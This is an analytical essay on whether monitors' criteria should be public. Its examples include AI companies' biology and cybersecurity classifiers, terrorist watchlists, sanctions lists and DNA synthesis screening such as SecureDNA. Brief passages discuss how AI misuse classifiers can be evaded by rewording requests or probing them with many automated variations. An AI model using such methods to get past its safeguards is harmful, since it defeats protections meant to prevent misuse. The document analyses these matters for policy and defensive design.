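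pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledged that the restrictions would frustrate legitimate biologists. An AI company has more reason than a watchlist nominator to care about such complaints, because a customer notices the block and can take their business elsewhere.

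Two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on the rewritten constitution and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. It did not publish the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless health questions are still switched. An 85% reduction would leave 6% of them switched if the starting rate was 40%, or 0.6% if it was 4%.

The improvement mostly helped people with questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic told biologists and chemists in *Expanding support for scientists* that they would be limited to Opus models for the time being.

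Anthropic's criterion deliberately covers dual-use research, so a blocked virologist doesn't count as a false positive. The company could therefore bring its false positive rate close to zero and still block the people with the best reasons to ask.

A change of definition can also look like a gain in accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the September version of the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had blocked. Anthropic disclosed the decision, but outsiders can't tell how much the classifier has improved without knowing how much of the 60% the decision explains.

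### Exemptions for vetted scientists

Both companies mainly respond to the biologists by checking who they are. By May 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after staff examined their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted people and organisations, who use the Mythos version of the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

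In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply for access to its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so scientists who get past the broad classifier accept closer monitoring in return.

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is for vetted organisations but still blocks the highest-risk kinds of help. The company has gone further with a specialist model, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, which it trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, relying mainly on vetting the users. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises more such access for institutions that work on biological defence.

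OpenAI can also tighten the boundary for particular people. It trained Astra with a stricter setting for high-risk situations, which covers more dual-use questions, and it can apply stricter blocking to suspicious accounts. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers, much as a DNA company may treat two customers differently when they order the same gene.

Vetting reintroduces a list, but of people the company trusts rather than suspects. A laboratory that is turned down at least knows which decision to dispute. Vetting is hardest for scientists without an established institution, because OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations and Anthropic has examined the applicant's organisation as well as the planned use.

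### The US government's part in 2026

NIST will decide which DNA sequences count as dangerous for federally funded research, but no US agency has published a comparable definition for AI models. The government has influenced how one company defines misuse, though.

On June 12, 2026, after officials learned of the Amazon researchers' findings, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then worked with the government on the retrained cybersecurity classifier, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

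Anthropic maintained that the behaviour was routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. If that is right, government pressure led the company to block something harmless, along with some ordinary programming. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the other models it had tested, so researchers could repeat the comparison.

In biology, the government's known role concerns the exemptions. Anthropic worked with the government to develop its access programme for life scientists and enrol the first participants. The company has not said whether officials choose the participants or only advise on the rules, a difference that matters to a foreign laboratory that wants to join.

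Anthropic has also promised designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so the partners can test both before release. It wants a standard for the whole industry that is voluntary at first and eventually written into law.

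## Whether publishing criteria helps people evade them

Many bodies that keep a criterion secret justify the secrecy by arguing that publication would teach people how to avoid being flagged. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, complain that officials and companies rarely spell this argument out, and call blanket versions of it overblown. Many of their examples come from hiring and other everyday decisions, so their conclusion needs checking against monitors that look for terrorists or weapon-makers.

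The argument needs four premises:

1. The monitor's targets read what the list-keeper publishes.
2. They can change the feature that triggers the flag.
3. The change costs them little.
4. Without publication, they would not have known what to change.

If all four conditions hold, publishing the criteria lets through people the monitor would have caught, but publication does much less harm if any condition fails. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who prefers tall applicants for a job stacking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't cheat by changing their height, but can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily.

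People can change their behaviour in response to published criteria without evading them. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing a system's estimate of some quality without changing the quality itself. If a system judges people's health by their fitness trackers, someone who straps the tracker to a dog is gaming it, but someone who takes up exercise is not. By the same test, a man who stops sending money to a bomb-maker because he has read the watchlist criterion has been deterred by the published rule and hasn't evaded the list.

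Bambauer and Zarsky sort gaming into four types, which require different knowledge:

| Type | Example | Equivalent against a monitor | What the evader has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Smugglers take roads without checkpoints | Posting a film on a platform that doesn't use shared hashes | Where the monitor operates |
| Altered conduct | Buying carrots without eating them, to look healthy | A drug courier buys a ticket early, by card | The criterion |
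| Altered input | Reporting a false income to the tax office | Giving a false birth date when booking a flight | Which details the monitor compares |
| Obfuscation | More than a million Facebook users "checked in" at the Standing Rock protest to hide the real protesters | Sending many innocent travellers who fit the profile along with one courier | The criterion |

Keeping a criterion secret does little to stop people from avoiding it or giving false information. Travellers already know that Secure Flight uses their name, birth date and gender, because they have to supply them.

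### Who reads the rules

Evading a published criterion takes information, time and effort, so some misusers will never look it up. The legal scholar William Stuntz thought most criminals were not very bright but the most dangerous terrorists were "smart and well-motivated". In a 2006 essay that Cofone and Strandburg quote, he called it crazy to debate police tactics in public while such people listened.

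If Stuntz was right, the few who adapt may be the ones who would do the most harm. Counting how many misusers a monitor catches would then understate the damage from publishing its criteria.

### What it costs to change

Cofone and Strandburg argue that people game a system only if it is worth their while. In symbols, a misuser gains by changing a feature when

*q* × *V* > *C*

where *V* is the value of escaping the monitor, *q* is the chance that the change works and *C* is what the change costs. Publication raises *q*, because the misuser no longer has to guess what to change.

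In an invented example, *V* is 100, and *q* is 20% when the criterion is secret and 90% when it is public. A change that costs 5 is worth making either way, since even a guess has an expected value of 20, while a change that costs 150 is never worth making. Publication affects only changes that cost between 20 and 90.

This helps explain why criminals take many precautions without reading any rules. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, whom Cofone and Strandburg also quote, expects criminals to stop using their own cars if police track number plates, and to use disposable phones if police intercept calls. Both precautions are cheap and require only a rough idea of what the police do.

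A published criterion is hardest to evade when it names something the misuser needs. Someone who wants a working gene from a dangerous virus can't avoid a rule against ordering that gene without giving up the plan or at least finding another supplier. Similarly, a group can't remove the propaganda from its film without making the film useless to the group. Evasion is easier when the criterion is only a sign of misuse. If last-minute air tickets bought with cash are treated as a sign of drug smuggling, a courier can buy a ticket two weeks earlier by card and carry the same drugs.

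Even giving up cash payments and late booking may be harder for smugglers than it seems. Cofone and Strandburg point out that cash leaves less of a trail, and that late booking may reflect how smugglers' supply chains work. An outsider can't always tell from a criterion's wording which signs a misuser could easily drop.

A public criterion can also describe an essential feature of the material while the matching rule relies on an incidental one. GIFCT's criterion concerns what a film shows, but an edit that viewers barely notice can change the film's hash. In such cases, the list-keeper could safely publish the criterion but would have more reason to hide the hashes and the threshold. AI misuse classifiers have a similar gap between the criterion and what they detect, because people can word the same request in many ways.

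Cofone and Strandburg expect complex classifiers to be hard to game because a person would have to understand how hundreds of features combine and then change many of them together. This is a good argument about loan applicants, but it is weaker for an attacker whose software can send thousands of variations to an AI model, because trial and error can work without any understanding of the classifier.

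### Designing a rule that can be public

Computer scientists have studied how to write rules that still work when everyone knows them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school announced that it considered the number of books at home in admissions, parents could buy many books that nobody reads.

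Their model is a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts a person (+1) or rejects them (−1). "Contestant" sees *f* and may change from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person whom *f* would reject makes the change if *f* accepts *y* and

*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2

Whoever sets the criteria can plan for evasion by announcing a stricter threshold than the one they actually want. Suppose a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to every family. The school announces that it requires 140. A family with 101 books buys 39 more and gets in, while a family with 95 doesn't buy the 45 it needs because they would cost more than the place is worth. The school admits exactly the children it wanted without keeping anything secret, but some qualified families have to buy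 books they don't need.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do here, where they are the price of the extra books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software would defeat the message's purpose. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had estimated the costs badly.

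For a monitor, raising the bar means flagging more broadly, so that people who adapt still meet the criterion. This also flags more harmless people, as happened to biologists when Anthropic added a "safety margin" to Fable 5's classifiers. Hardt and colleagues accept that this kind of analysis may sometimes show that secrecy is necessary.

Bambauer and Zarsky note that list-keepers can also collect more data, change the rule often, add randomness or rely on features that people can't easily change. If an airport searches some passengers at random, for example, a courier runs some risk whatever ticket he buys. Cofone and Strandburg add that the people who choose between secrecy and a rule that is harder to evade have interests of their own. Secrecy is often cheaper for them and hides their mistakes.

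### How much detection publication could cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A secret monitor catches 90% of misusers. If the list-keeper publishes the criterion, 30% of misusers adapt and the rest carry on as before. If *t* is the share of adapters that the monitor still catches, its overall detection rate is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × *t*

| | Criterion secret | Public, names something essential | Public, names an incidental sign |
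|---|---|---|---|
| Detection among adapters (*t*) | no adapters | 85% | 10% |
| Overall detection | 90% | 88.5% | 66% |
| Misusers missed per 1,000 | 100 | 115 | 340 |

Publishing the criterion causes a drop of 1.5 percentage points in one case and 24 in the other, although the same number of people read it and tried to evade it in each case.

Outside criticism could make up for the smaller loss from publishing the essential criterion. If outsiders noticed gaps in it, and fixing them raised detection by three points among both adapters and everyone else, the public monitor would catch 91.5%, more than the secret one. Criticism could not make up for the loss from publishing the incidental sign, because even if the monitor caught everyone who didn't adapt, it would catch only 73% overall.

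The table also treats all misusers as equally dangerous. If the 30% who adapt would cause 80% of the harm, as Stuntz's view of terrorists suggests they might, the monitor with the essential criterion still catches the people responsible for 86% of the harm, compared with 26% for the monitor with the incidental sign.

A list-keeper could estimate *t* before publishing anything by giving the criterion to testers and paying them to evade the monitor. NIST plans to test DNA screening tools by trying to get past them, and those tests could supply such an estimate. Without one, anyone who claims that publication would ruin a monitor is guessing about *t*.

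### Whether secrecy keeps people ignorant

The table's first column applies only if nobody discovers a secret criterion. If 10% of misusers learn the incidental sign anyway, the secret monitor catches 82% of misusers, and publication lowers the catch rate by 16 points rather than 24.

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key, which its users can quickly replace, should need to be secret. A list-keeper applying this principle to monitoring would publish the criterion and keep secret only things it can change quickly, such as which passengers will get a random search. But the principle is advice on design, and it doesn't make it safe to publish a criterion that works only because nobody knows it.

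The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when this advice applies outside cryptography. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article of that name. Swire begins with two slogans that can't both be right everywhere, "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". He then separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders:

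| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source | Public domain |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing | Military |

Different parts of a target list can belong in different cells. The list of dangerous organisms fits best under open source, since an expert attacker would learn little from it and publication lets scientists correct it. GIFCT's hashes fit under information sharing, because platforms need them but they would also help someone check whether an edited film still matched. The name of a suspect under investigation belongs in the military cell.

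Swire also argues that secrecy works well against a first attack but much less well if attackers can easily probe a defence and learn from each attempt. Someone who sees a yes or no after each attempt can find a threshold among 64 possible values in six attempts by halving the range each time. Hardt and colleagues warn for similar reasons that secrecy "is not a robust solution". Outsiders can learn a rule from its results, as German volunteers tried to do by pooling people's data to reverse-engineer the credit scores of the company SCHUFA.

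Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, explains that Swire uses a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. When the police tap a phone, *L* is close to zero because the person using it hears nothing unusual. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, had already treated surveillance separately from other defences on this point. In a comment on Shostack's blog, Swire called surveillance "the one clear area" where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

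The response to a match therefore affects how long a criterion can stay secret. People can learn something about the criteria from a blocked upload, a refused boarding pass or an unanswered chemistry question, but not from a report sent to an investigator without their knowledge. List-keepers could protect their criteria by making responses invisible, as Anthropic briefly planned to do with requests for help in developing AI models, but then innocent people would not know they had anything to complain about.

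### The price of keeping people in the dark

Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, extended Hardt and colleagues' model to people who don't know the rule *f* and act on an estimate of it, *f̂*. They define the price of opacity as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

The first term is the classifier's error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that the classifier would make fewer mistakes if its rule were public.

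Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using the robust algorithm from the earlier work. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when simulated applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and still about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

The errors arise because a robust rule is designed on the assumption that people will respond to it correctly. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details. Most of the people she knew had been refused, so she misjudged what the lender wanted, changed her details and lost the loan. Applicants with few connections fared worst, because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

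This is good evidence that secrecy can harm honest people, but it doesn't refute the evasion argument. In the model, keeping the rule secret can only turn acceptances into rejections. The "price of opacity" is the share of qualified people wrongly rejected because of secrecy, minus the share of unqualified people rightly rejected because of it. The researchers found cases where it was negative, meaning secrecy made decisions more accurate.

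A lender may care about both groups equally, but an agency that fears missed attackers far more than wrongful searches would accept a high price of opacity. The model also uses the same robust rule whether it is secret or public. If a list-keeper relies on a flimsy sign instead because the rule is secret, a leak could do far more damage than the model allows for.

### Telling people that they are on the list

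In its January 2025 report on the terrorist watchlist, PCLOB split over whether the government should tell Americans who are repeatedly searched that they are on the list. Board member Beth Williams dissented. Her colleagues Sharon Bradford Franklin and Edward Felten replied that such people can already infer that they are listed.

The arithmetic largely supports Franklin and Felten. PCLOB counted about 6,000 Americans on the watchlist, or roughly one in 57,000. Suppose an ordinary passenger has a 5% chance of extra screening on any flight and someone on the list has a 95% chance. A passenger who gets extra screening on three flights in a row then has about an 11% chance of being on the list. That chance rises to about 70% after four flights in a row and 98% after five.

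The inference fails for people who only share a name with a suspect, because they may also be searched every time. An innocent namesake would therefore learn more from official notice than a suspect would, since the suspect has other reasons to expect to be on the list.

Telling people they are on the list would still reveal something. A suspect who is 98% sure of being listed may behave differently from one who has a letter from the government confirming it. If the government reliably told everyone who qualified, a person who had been searched many times without getting a letter would learn that they were probably not on the list. A group planning an attack could use that to choose who should travel, though it could learn much the same by sending its members on a few ordinary flights.

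The case against notice is much stronger for people who have never had an unusual search, since they have nothing from which to infer that they are listed. Telling anybody who asked would let a group check the list name by name. Limiting notice to people with repeated searches avoids most of this danger.

By April 2026 Williams was the only member left on the board, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), so the colleagues who had argued with her about notice were gone. The question may soon matter to more Americans. In *How the Trump administration is using a post-9/11 counterterrorism tool at home*, Yousef (2026) reported for NPR on December 1 that there was growing evidence that the government was using its counterterrorism methods domestically.

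### Sanctions lists, which have to be public

Governments publish the names of the people and companies under financial sanctions. Anyone can read the US Treasury's main list and those of the United Nations and the European Union. Every bank has to apply these lists, as do exporters, insurers and many small firms, so a government could not give the names to all of them and keep its list secret.

Swire's model predicts this choice. He argues that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when no channel reaches only friendly parties, and when nobody can order the defenders to put a defence in place.

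As the evasion argument assumes, people under sanctions know they are listed. Many can adapt by moving assets into a relative's name or trading through a front company. Governments publish the lists anyway because sanctions work by getting others to refuse business rather than by surprising the target. A businessman who knows he is on the list still can't force a bank to deal with him openly.

The Treasury has responded to front companies with a broader public rule. It blocks any company in which people under sanctions together own at least half, even if the company itself is not on the list. Ownership is closer to an essential feature than a company's name is, since owners who want to escape the rule have to reduce their combined stake below half or hide it, and either can be costly.

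The need for secrecy also depends on timing. Governments keep planned sanctions secret until they take effect, because a target with advance notice could move the money first. Once a bank has frozen the account, there is little left to hide from its owner, who needs to know about the entry to contest it in court.

The No Fly List resembles a sanctions list in this respect, because it works by stopping people from boarding, and they find out when that happens. The watchlist's use in investigations depends much more on people not knowing they are listed. Officials who use an argument about surveillance to defend the secrecy of the whole watchlist are also applying it to the No Fly List, which works differently.

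### Three leaks

Leaks offer a rough test of the evasion argument, because they make a list or criterion public against the list-keeper's wishes.

In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it described as the Australian communications regulator's blacklist of web addresses. Australia was then considering making internet providers block sites on such a list. Alongside illegal material, the leaked list included online poker sites and a Queensland dentist's website. The government denied that the first leaked version was the real blacklist, though the communications minister conceded that a later version seemed close to it. The minister also said that hackers had taken over the dentist's site. If so, the entry may have been justified at first, but nobody removed it after the problem ended.

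The US leak in July 2014 is the most relevant of the three, because it exposed a criterion rather than a list of entries. The Intercept reported that the watchlisting guidance allowed officials to put somebody on the list without "concrete facts" or "irrefutable evidence". The next month it published figures showing that Dearborn, a Michigan city of 96,000 people with a large Arab-American population, ranked second to New York among US cities for people on the watchlist. Dawud Walid, who ran the Michigan branch of a Muslim civil rights group, said that to his knowledge no Muslim from Dearborn had committed a terrorist act against the United States.

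That second article describes nobody using the guidance to escape the watchlist. The National Counterterrorism Center sent a statement praising the watchlist system as a "critical layer" of defence, and the article reports no complaint from the center that the earlier leak had helped terrorists. But only a month had passed since the leak, and the center did not answer the reporters' questions.

In January 2023 a Swiss hacker found a 2019 copy of the No Fly List on an unprotected server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional US airline. It had more than 1.5 million entries, compared with the 47,000 people on the No Fly List in 2013. Aliases and alternative spellings probably account for much of the difference. The copy contained names and birth dates but not the reasons for listing people, so readers could learn more from it about the list's scope than about its errors.

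The CommuteAir leak also shows why a widely shared list is hard to keep secret. If 100 organisations each have a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%.

These leaks are known for the errors and the reach they exposed, not for helping suspects get away, but that is only weak evidence that no suspect used them. A site owner who moved to a new address, or a group that sent a different traveller, would have had no reason to announce it, and an agency that noticed might have classified what it found. If evasion followed all three leaks, and the public had a one-in-four chance of hearing about it each time, the chance of the public hearing of no evasion at all would still be 42%.

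## When the list itself contains dangerous information

The evasion argument concerns people whom the monitor would otherwise catch. But a catalogue of the genes that make pathogens harmful could also show someone who would never order from a screened company what is worth attempting, and better screening would not prevent that.

Target lists vary widely in how much dangerous information they contain. A stranger who reads the No Fly List learns nothing about how to attack an airliner, but a list of web addresses for internet providers to block can serve as a directory to illegal images.

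The two risks are easy to confuse in DNA screening because secrecy can address both. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the goals of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, meaning enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This goal reflects a worry about evasion that would disappear if every supplier screened equally well, but a description of how a pathogen causes disease stays dangerous however good the screening is.

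A list-keeper can replace a criterion once people have learned to evade it, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous fact after it is published. That is a reason to withhold information when in doubt, although companies screen with a worse list in the meantime.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave this kind of risk its usual name. It defines information hazards as risks from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A list of DNA sequences can create three of the types the paper describes. Data hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Idea hazards come from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Attention hazards arise when pointing to something increases the risk, even though the information is already known.

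The danger of publishing something depends on what publication adds. Suppose *n* people would misuse a piece of information if they had it. A share *q*₀ of them would find it anyway, and publication raises that share to *q*₁. Publication then adds

*n* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

misusers. In an invented example, *n* is 10. If the information is in textbooks, publication might raise the share from 95% to 99%, which adds 0.4 misusers on average. If it is known only to a few specialists, publication might raise the share from 2% to 80%, which adds 7.8. The information could be equally deadly in both cases.

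### What each kind of entry adds

| What the list-keeper publishes | What a reader gains |
|---|---|
| Names of regulated organisms | Almost nothing, because governments already publish them |
| Genome sequences from public collections | A shorter search |
| Notes on what each gene contributes to disease | Scattered expert knowledge in one place |
| A threat that nobody has described in public | The threat itself |
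| The fact that experts consider a known sequence dangerous | A reason to look at it more closely |

Official lists of organisms are often years behind the science. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bacterium that causes an anthrax-like disease. Scientists identified the bacterium in 2010, and the US government added it to the select agent list in 2016. By then, specialists could hardly have learned anything new from the entry.

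*Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 proposal for screening DNA by function, grades hazards in much the same way. It recommends that developers of new screening models start with well-known protein toxins, whose biology is already so widely documented that more data adds very little hazard. It also warns that data on hazardous functions is inherently sensitive, and that working on it outside secure institutions could be a risk.

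Notes on what genes do are the hardest to grade. Each fact may come from a published paper, but few people could assemble them all. A database that collects these facts would save every synthesis company years of reading, but it would also save an attacker that work.

The last row of the table applies even if the list gives no reasons. Public collections hold millions of sequences that nobody has looked at closely, and an entry draws attention to one of them. Publishing the reasons can add to the hazard. Millett and colleagues want list-keepers to record why they include each pathogen, so that others can recognise similar ones, but they caution against publishing new ways to cause harm. Critics need those reasons to challenge an entry and hold the list-keeper accountable, but for some entries the reasons are the most dangerous thing to publish.

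### The argument over a shared annotated database

Diggans and Leproust (2019), two employees of the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, argued for openness in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. They called for a shared database of risky sequences that would also explain how each one contributes to harm and in what biological context. Like other supporters of a functional criterion, they saw lists of organisms as only a stand-in for the potential to do harm. Interpreting matches generally takes someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics, which becomes very expensive as orders increase and discourages small companies from screening at all.

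Diggans and Leproust considered giving access only to synthesis companies and others with a "need to know". They decided against it because it would shut out researchers who could help predict which sequences are dangerous, and they thought the benefits of public release far outweighed the risk of misuse. Their model was computer security, where public catalogues of software flaws help defenders build systems that detect attacks.

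They conceded that a software flaw is much easier to fix than a biological one, which may need a vaccine, but replied that a flat list of the genes involved in a disease "is not a recipe". That is a fair defence of a flat list, but the database they wanted would also have explained mechanisms and contexts, so the reply covers only the least dangerous part of their proposal. The comparison with software is also weak on timing, because a software company can often send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while people could remain exposed to a newly publicised biological threat for years.

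Their point about risk has held up better. In *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Wheeler, Carter and colleagues agree that a shared database would spare companies from deciding alone what counts as dangerous. But they warn that a highly curated one, if widely shared, could show malicious people new ways to cause harm.

Wheeler and colleagues' own tool, the Common Mechanism, avoids most of the problem by limiting its first hazard database to sequences that occur in regulated pathogens and toxins and that public databases had already linked to disease or toxicity. They judged that releasing this database would pose a minimal information hazard, and its release lets anyone check that the software "will not flag sequences for unexpected reasons". But it covers only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse. They suggest that later databases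 with newer material might go only to approved users, such as synthesis companies and toolmakers.

Others doubted that a shared database was practical. Epstein and colleagues recount that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, responding to the 2010 federal guidance, thought it would take significant resources and probably fail to keep up with biology. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded the same year that predicting risk from genetic data was not possible and would not be soon. Millett and colleagues believe this has changed, partly because of research funded by the US intelligence community. Gronvall's point about resources still applies to NIST, which now has to maintain such a list without assured funding.

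Secrecy also had drawbacks in the intelligence-funded work. According to Wheeler and colleagues, the resulting databases and tools were not widely available, and people in other countries found it hard to trust them fully because they were developed behind closed doors. A synthesis company abroad had little reason to decide which customers to question based on a list it couldn't read from organisations with close ties to American intelligence.

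Even if only synthesis companies received a readable database, many copies would be in circulation, and any of them could leak, as an airline's copy of the No Fly List did. Diggans and Leproust mentioned in passing a more modest option, which was to let suppliers screen against the database without giving them the database itself.

### How SecureDNA hides both the list and the order

SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a non-profit foundation in Switzerland, works this way. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, describe its design in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. The system has to protect both the customer's order, which may be a trade secret, and the list, which could help an attacker.

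Ordinary hashing would protect neither. The software compares short stretches of DNA, and there are few enough plausible ones that somebody who obtained the hashes could hash them all and see which matched. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into every hash, and keeps the key away from both the synthesis company and the server that stores the list. Screening takes five steps:

1. The people who compile the list cut each controlled sequence into short overlapping pieces and discard any piece that also occurs in a known harmless sequence. Separate computers called keyservers help turn the remaining pieces into keyed hashes, which go to a database server.
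2. When a customer places an order, the synthesis company's software cuts it up in the same way and "blinds" each piece by combining it with a random number.
3. The keyservers apply the secret key to the blinded pieces, which look random to them.
4. The company's software removes the random number. It now has the keyed hashes of the pieces, and sends them to the database server.
5. The database server answers whether any of them match its list. If one does and the customer has no authorisation, the company should refuse to make the DNA.

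Blinding works because the software can undo its own step after the keyserver has done its part. As a toy version, let the piece be the number 7, the random number 5 and the key 3. The company sends 7 × 5 = 35. The keyserver multiplies by 3 and returns 105. The company divides by 5 and gets 21, which is 7 × 3, the piece combined with the key. In general, for a piece *x*, a random number *r* and a key *k*,

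(*x* × *r* × *k*) / *r* = *x* × *k*

With ordinary multiplication, the company could find the key by dividing 21 by 7. SecureDNA instead uses elliptic curve operations that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis company | Whether anything in the order matches | The rest of the list |
| Keyservers | How much the company is screening | The order, the hashes and the list |
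| Database server | The length of the order, whether pieces recur in other orders, and which entries matched | The rest of the order, and the list in readable form |

A dishonest company might try to reconstruct the list by sending guesses. The keyservers limit each company to roughly the number of requests a real DNA manufacturer would need, so this would take impossibly long.

Anyone who obtained the key could work out both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits the key among five keyservers, any three of which can process a request. The method, which Shamir invented, uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. If the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each keyserver holds one point on the curve, the points from two keyservers reveal nothing about the key, because infinitely many parabolas pass through them. The keyservers never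 assemble the key, because each applies its own share and the company's software combines the results.

SecureDNA changes the shares every week or two, so an attacker has to break into three keyservers within the same period. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in that time, the chance of at least three being compromised would be about one in 100,000. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a flaw in software that all five use could expose them together. Splitting the key also doesn't protect against an organisation that controls three of the keyservers.

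### What customers get in place of the list

Neither the synthesis company nor its customer can read the list used to decide whether an order goes through, but both can read the general criteria. By default, the list covers sequences controlled by the Australia Group or national regulations, viruses described in the scientific literature as potential pandemic pathogens, and some other human viruses that could be misused. The company can choose a different set.

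After each check, the company gets a signed and dated receipt that identifies the version of the database used. With this receipt, the company can show a regulator that it screened an order against a current list. The receipt doesn't prove that the entries in that version were correct. Proving that would require further cryptography or an inspector.

When an order matches an entry that is already public, the software shows which part matched, what organism it came from and which export rules apply. A biologist can then dispute the match on scientific grounds. Companies can also read the code that runs on their own computers, because SecureDNA publishes it.

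Outsiders have used that code to examine the system. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found that SecureDNA's designers had rigorously proved the underlying cryptography sound, but that the written descriptions of the working system lacked precisely stated security goals. Such goals matter more when the list is secret, because customers have to rely on promises about how the system behaves, and nobody can test those promises unless they are stated precisely.

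SecureDNA's designers have also published results from real orders. They screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made, and found that the system would have refused 0.27% of them if no customer had authorisation. It raised no false alarms on known sequences, which was almost guaranteed because the designers had already removed from the list any piece found in a known harmless sequence. It raised 30 false alarms, about one in 5,000 orders, on sequences missing from public collections, which is a more informative result. Baum and colleagues estimate that this rate would mean about four wrongful refusals a day worldwide, compared with about 50 requests a day from scientists who need controlled DNA.

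Scientists in the second group can get an exemption. Their biosafety officer approves and digitally signs a list of the organisms or genes they work with, and the database then ignores matches to those entries in their laboratory's orders. The exemption helps people with a legitimate need for a listed sequence, but it doesn't correct an entry that should never have been on the list.

Baum and colleagues suggest that countries could one day use the system to screen for emerging threats without publicly acknowledging them. This would avoid the attention hazard, because nobody would see that experts had started to worry about a particular sequence. It would also let a government add an entry without outsiders knowing. Three keyservers have to cooperate to process a new entry, much like the safe-deposit box with several keys that Trask and colleagues recommend. But the sequences are hidden from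 the keyservers that hash them, so their operators could not tell whether an entry was a gene from a deadly virus or one that a foreign competitor uses to make a vaccine, and would have no grounds to object to either.

A wrongful entry of this kind would be easier to notice than the hidden leaflets on the phone scanner's list, because the vaccine company would see its order refused. But when a justified secret entry blocks an ordinary-looking order, the customer also learns that somebody considers the sequence dangerous, so each refusal reveals a little about the list even if it is perfectly encrypted.

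### Tiered access to a study of AI-designed proteins

Researchers face a similar choice when they study the weaknesses of screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, found that screening tools could not reliably detect some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and that updating the tools greatly improved detection. Readers would normally expect to see the data and code behind such a finding.

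The project's leaders at Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to release. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The researchers had already delayed publication until the updates were in wide use, as security researchers often do with a serious software flaw. The delay reduced the danger of evasion but did not settle what people might learn from the data itself.

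IBBIS, the Geneva organisation that runs the Common Mechanism, manages a tiered access system that gives vetted people different amounts of sensitive material. Researchers apply with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. The tiers run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

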